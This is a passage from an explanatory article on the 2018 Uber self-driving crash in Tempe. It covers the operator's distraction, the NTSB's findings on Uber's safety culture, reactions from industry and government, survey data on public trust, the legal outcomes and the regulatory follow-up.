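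The evidence contradicts much of this account. Video from inside the car shows her taking a phone out of a backpack while still in Uber's garage and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Tempe police obtained Hulu records showing that her account had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for 42 minutes, as Claims Journal (2018) reported. The stream ran from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., covering all her time on public roads that night. She had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes, and it had shown nothing that needed a response.

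The NTSB also analysed where the operator looked. She looked towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

The police analysed a shorter period and got a similar result. They found that the driver looked down 204 times in the 11.8 miles before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Courthouse News reported that her eyes were off the road for almost seven of the nearly 22 minutes the car was moving, or about 32 per cent.

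Hulu's records cannot show whether Vasquez was watching the programme, and the camera could not show what was on the console. The inference that she was looking at the phone rests on the records and footage together, and on her facial expressions. The police wrote that while looking down she sometimes appeared to "show a smirk or laugh". The inference is strong, and the NTSB adopted it.

How much time the safety driver lost depends on when an attentive driver would have noticed Herzberg. IIHS assumed that Herzberg became visible only 80 feet away, as in the dashcam video. On that assumption, a driver who took one second to react would have hit her at about 30 mph. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the video made the street look much darker than it was.

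The NTSB made a better estimate, that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Until 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was finishing a gentle curve, where drivers do not usually scan outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her at first. The car then entered the straight, 243 feet from the point of impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of entering it could have stopped in time. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact.

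### Operator or company

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cited studies of people monitoring simulated industrial systems and air traffic, as well as a ship's grounding, in which operators failed to supervise automation properly. NTSB chairman Sumwalt likewise told the US Senate that drivers "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance" (*Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2019).

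This explanation accounts better for a wandering gaze than for watching a television show. Vasquez had put the phone on the console before the car left the garage, and the NTSB called the 26.5-second look "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Complacency may still explain why she thought she could get away with it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took that view in a concurring statement, citing her 73 uneventful trips on the route. He also stressed that she knew the rule against using a phone.

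In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber ATG had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent their complacency. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. At the time of the crash, Uber ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager solely responsible for the risks of testing on public roads. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before that night.

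The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired. Her impairment is the least certain of these factors, because the agency found only that it had "possibly" led to her decision to cross and acknowledged that sober people regularly cross away from crosswalks. Landsberg gave it more weight, writing that she had about ten times a therapeutic dose of methamphetamine in her system. Anticipating a charge of victim-blaming, he added that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety.

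David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, focused on Uber's decisions, saying that the company had chosen "to forgo a safety net" while teaching an unproven system to drive. The Tempe detectives had concentrated on Vasquez. The NTSB's report supports both views. Its statement of probable cause includes her role, but 11 of its 19 findings concern Uber ATG's technology, supervision or safety culture, and only two concern her attention.

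Vasquez was the last person who could have prevented the crash, and she had ample time to do so. But Uber ATG had made her attention almost the only protection against its software's errors, and it had also stopped putting a second operator in the car. A lapse like hers was foreseeable because the company had already caught 18 operators using their phones. The case for putting more of the responsibility on Uber is therefore stronger than the wording of the probable cause suggests, even though Vasquez broke a rule she knew.

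## How companies, governments, courts and the public responded

Companies and governments made most of their decisions about testing before 24 May 2018, when the NTSB published its first findings from the car's data. Until then, they had the police statements, the dashcam video and a newspaper report on how often Uber's cars needed a human to intervene.

### Who stopped testing and who carried on

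Uber was the first developer to suspend testing, taking its self-driving cars off the roads in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto on Monday 19 March (Korosec 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). Other developers then had to decide what the crash meant for their own cars without knowing what had gone wrong.

On 20 March, Boston's transportation commissioner, Gina Fiandaca, asked two start-ups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to stop testing on public streets as a precaution. NuTonomy complied, according to BloombergQuint's *NuTonomy Temporarily Halts Self-Driving Tests After Boston Asks* (2018). Mayor Marty Walsh described the pause as lasting "a couple of days" and said the crash raised the question of who would regulate the industry, according to WBUR's *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality* (2018).

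On 28 March, before the cause of the crash was known, Walsh told WBZ NewsRadio 1030 (2018) that the tests could resume. The city had reviewed the two companies' safety procedures and kept its existing conditions, which included emergency braking on every car and a competent driver, according to CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*. In May the NTSB reported that Uber had switched off emergency braking on the Volvo involved in the Tempe crash.

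Toyota announced on 22 March that it was pausing tests on public roads in Japan, California and Michigan. It said it could not speculate about the cause and wanted to give its test drivers time to "emotionally process" the death, according to Agence France-Presse's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). Toyota continued testing semi-autonomous cars on closed circuits.

Nvidia, which supplied some of Uber's self-driving technology, suspended its own tests worldwide on 27 March. It had been testing in California, New Jersey, Japan and Germany. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "We don't know what happened," but he expected investment in the technology to rise. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 per cent that day, according to *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Roger Lanctot, an analyst quoted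 in the report, thought the company had no choice because a death caused by a robot car was likely to provoke fear and outrage.

Neither company that paused testing said it had found a fault in its own cars, so the pauses are poor evidence of what engineers thought about safety. Most large developers kept testing. Automotive Fleet listed Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Waymo as still doing so. General Motors kept its plan to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019, according to Quartz's *Despite Uber’s fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*.

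### Arizona and California

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's permission to test on 26 March, eight days after the crash and less than four weeks after he had signed his second order on automated cars. He wrote to Dara Khosrowshahi that public safety had "always been the emphasis" of Arizona's approach. Uber had already stopped testing voluntarily, as Transport Topics noted in *Uber Isolated by Partners and Competitors in Aftermath of Crash*, so the suspension only prevented it from restarting in Arizona whenever it chose. The suspension applied to Uber alone, and Waymo could keep carrying passengers around Phoenix.

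Uber's California permit was due to expire on 31 March, and on 27 March the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Uber had indicated that it would not renew the permit. The department had told Uber that any renewal would have to address the investigations into the Arizona crash. It was still preparing to open the state's roads further to other companies. From 2 April, KQED reported, the department could issue permits for cars with nobody inside, although it did not promise to approve any.

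Uber closed its Tempe operation for good on 23 May, the day before the NTSB's preliminary report came out. Pullen (2018), in *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*, cited the Arizona Republic's figure of 300 dismissed test drivers. This is somewhat more than the NTSB's count of operators and supervisors for March, so it may include other staff. Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) described the company's efforts to resume testing on other roads within months.

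### Reactions in other countries

The Japanese carmaker Toyota paused its self-driving tests, but Germany's BMW expressed its sympathy on 21 March and said its self-driving project would continue unchanged. An executive at South Korea's Hyundai said the company would move more cautiously, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*. Uber halted its own tests, including those in Toronto, Canada.

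British newspapers followed the story closely. On 21 March, the day the Tempe police released the video, The Times reported the police chief's early opinion under the headline "Driverless Uber car 'not to blame' for woman's death".

A week later, Mark Harris of the Guardian reported on emails between Uber and Ducey's office showing that the governor knew Uber would begin testing in August 2016, months before he publicly welcomed its cars. Ducey had also set up a committee of eight state employees in 2015 to oversee self-driving vehicles, and his office said it had met twice. These facts are more relevant to Arizona's part in the crash than anything in Ducey's letter of 26 March.

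### What surveys found

David Strickland, a former head of the federal road safety regulator, spoke for a coalition that lobbied for Uber, Waymo, Lyft and Volvo. He played down the risk of a wider backlash but said the industry had to "earn the public's trust". The best-known figures on public trust come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), which has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

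| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The first three figures come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. The 2019 figure comes from AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

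AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by telephone between 5 and 8 April 2018, about three weeks after Herzberg's death, with a margin of error of four percentage points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reported that 73 per cent of drivers said they would be "too afraid" to ride in a self-driving vehicle, 20 per cent would trust one and 7 per cent were unsure. Fear was more common among women (83 per cent) than men (63 per cent), and had risen most among millennials, from 49 to 64 per cent.

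AAA also found that 63 per cent of all adults surveyed said they would feel less safe walking or cycling on a road with self-driving vehicles.

The ten-point rise since December is probably real. If the December sample was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points. The cause is harder to establish because other crashes were also in the news. On 23 March, five days after Herzberg's death, a driver died in California in a Tesla Model X that was using Autopilot. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* linked the rise to both deaths. Insurance Journal (2018) also mentioned six crashes that General Motors had reported to California the previous autumn.

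Two national averages taken four months apart cannot separate the effects of these events. A survey between 19 and 22 March could have come closer, because it would have reached people after the Uber crash but before the Tesla one. Comparing people who had heard about Herzberg with similar people who had not could also have helped.

The AAA figures also change a lot without an obvious cause. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023, both larger changes than the one in spring 2018. Even after the crash, fear was lower than in early 2017, when it stood at 78 per cent, unchanged from a year earlier (Fortune 2017). Kelley Coyner, whose company helps communities plan self-driving fleets, told Government Technology that such ups and downs generally came "without explanation" and that the new result was "not conclusive". Coyner had a commercial interest in public acceptance,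 but the other AAA surveys support that caution. The crash probably contributed to the spring 2018 rise, but the surveys don't show by how much.

The closest recent comparison is AAA's survey of 888 drivers in January 2025, in which 61 per cent were afraid, 13 per cent trusting and 26 per cent unsure, according to InsideEVs. Fear and trust were both lower than in April 2018, and many more people were undecided. Some of this may reflect a change of method. Most of the 2025 respondents answered online, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, and people may be readier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer.

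In another series, AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with self-driving taxis and privately owned self-driving cars over the period. Its sample included only licensed drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation.

The most recent large US survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in February 2026, asked 5,119 adults about comfort instead of fear, and 71 per cent said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car. People can be uncomfortable without being afraid, so this figure does not show that opinion has stayed the same since 2018. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, also reported that 40 per cent of those who had taken such a ride would be very or extremely comfortable,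 compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. Riding may reassure people, but those who chose to try it were probably less worried to begin with.

People outside the United States are also uneasy about driverless cars. In a YouGov survey of eight countries, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy.

### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms on 28 March 2018, ten days after the crash. Her parents and son also hired lawyers. The settlement spared Uber a trial in which the husband's and daughter's lawyers could have questioned its managers under oath. Federal law bars NTSB reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, so the lawyers could not have used the agency's later findings at such a trial.

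The criminal case took more than five years. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe and would normally have handled the case, stepped aside in May 2018. It saw a potential conflict of interest because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving in 2016. The case went to Yavapai County, and Phoenix New Times reported that the Tempe police asked prosecutors there to charge Vasquez with manslaughter. Rick Romley, a former Maricopa county attorney, called it a "case of first impression", meaning one without precedent, and would not predict whether prosecutors would charge her.

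On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. She returned the question of Vasquez's liability to Maricopa County and recommended that the police gather more evidence. By then the public knew about Robbie Miller's warning email and the disabled emergency braking, but the NTSB did not publish its findings on Uber's safety culture until eight months later.

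Even so, those findings might not have changed Polk's decision, because a company can manage risk badly without committing a crime. The NTSB looks for whatever made a crash more likely, while a prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. The court postponed a trial planned for February 2021 because the case was complex and the two sides were still exchanging evidence. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

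There was a serious case for holding the car's safety driver responsible. Uber employed her to prevent this kind of collision, and she had a phone streaming a television show while she was supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, tiredness, drugs and any mechanical fault in the car as factors. She probably had time to act, and Uber's failures did not force her to look away. If working for a badly run company were a complete defence, nobody in her position would have a legal duty to people outside the car.

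Critics say prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although others had made the decisions that left so much depending on her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the blame for an automated system's failure falls on a human who had little control over it. The term only partly fits Vasquez because, although she had no say in the software, the disabled braking or the move to one operator per car, she could have put the phone away and taken the wheel.

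Vasquez's responsibility justified a charge, and probation was a modest penalty. The stronger complaint is that no one else was charged. Because she pleaded guilty and Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, neither case reached a trial that might have compared Vasquez's share of the responsibility with Uber's.

### The end of Uber's programme

Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018, after Pennsylvania's transportation department authorised the tests. By then it had published a 70-page safety report and put two people back in each car, as Miller had asked before the crash. Some employees still worried that the company was taking shortcuts to reach internal targets.

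Uber did not resume testing in San Francisco until 10 March 2020, and it stopped again six days later because of the coronavirus pandemic, according to The Robot Report. In Dallas, Toronto and Washington, humans drove its cars at all times. In December 2020 Uber sold ATG, its self-driving division, to Aurora Innovation, another self-driving company. Because of the crash, the division had lost nine months of road testing and its main test site, but the sale came 33 months later, during the pandemic, so the crash alone does not explain it.

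### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

In November 2019 the NTSB issued recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require anyone testing automated driving systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate each one. It asked Arizona to require an application before testing, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same. The NTSB also asked Uber ATG to finish setting up a formal safety management system, but Uber sold the division 13 months later.

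Each of the NTSB's recommendations to regulators would have added a check before testing began, but the rules that followed were weaker. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which helps it find problems only after they have caused a crash. Arizona passed a law on automated vehicles the same year. It required companies running cars without a human driver to file a written statement and a plan for dealing with the police, but it did not create the expert review that the NTSB wanted. The NTSB records formal responses to its recommendations in a public database. Its overview *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, summarises the safety issues in Tempe but does not give the status of the recommendations.

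That overview lists two open investigations, both involving Waymo cars. One concerns a car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while children were boarding. The other, which is closer to Herzberg's case, concerns a car with nobody inside that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road between stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the collision, and the child had only minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA opened its own evaluation five days after the crash.
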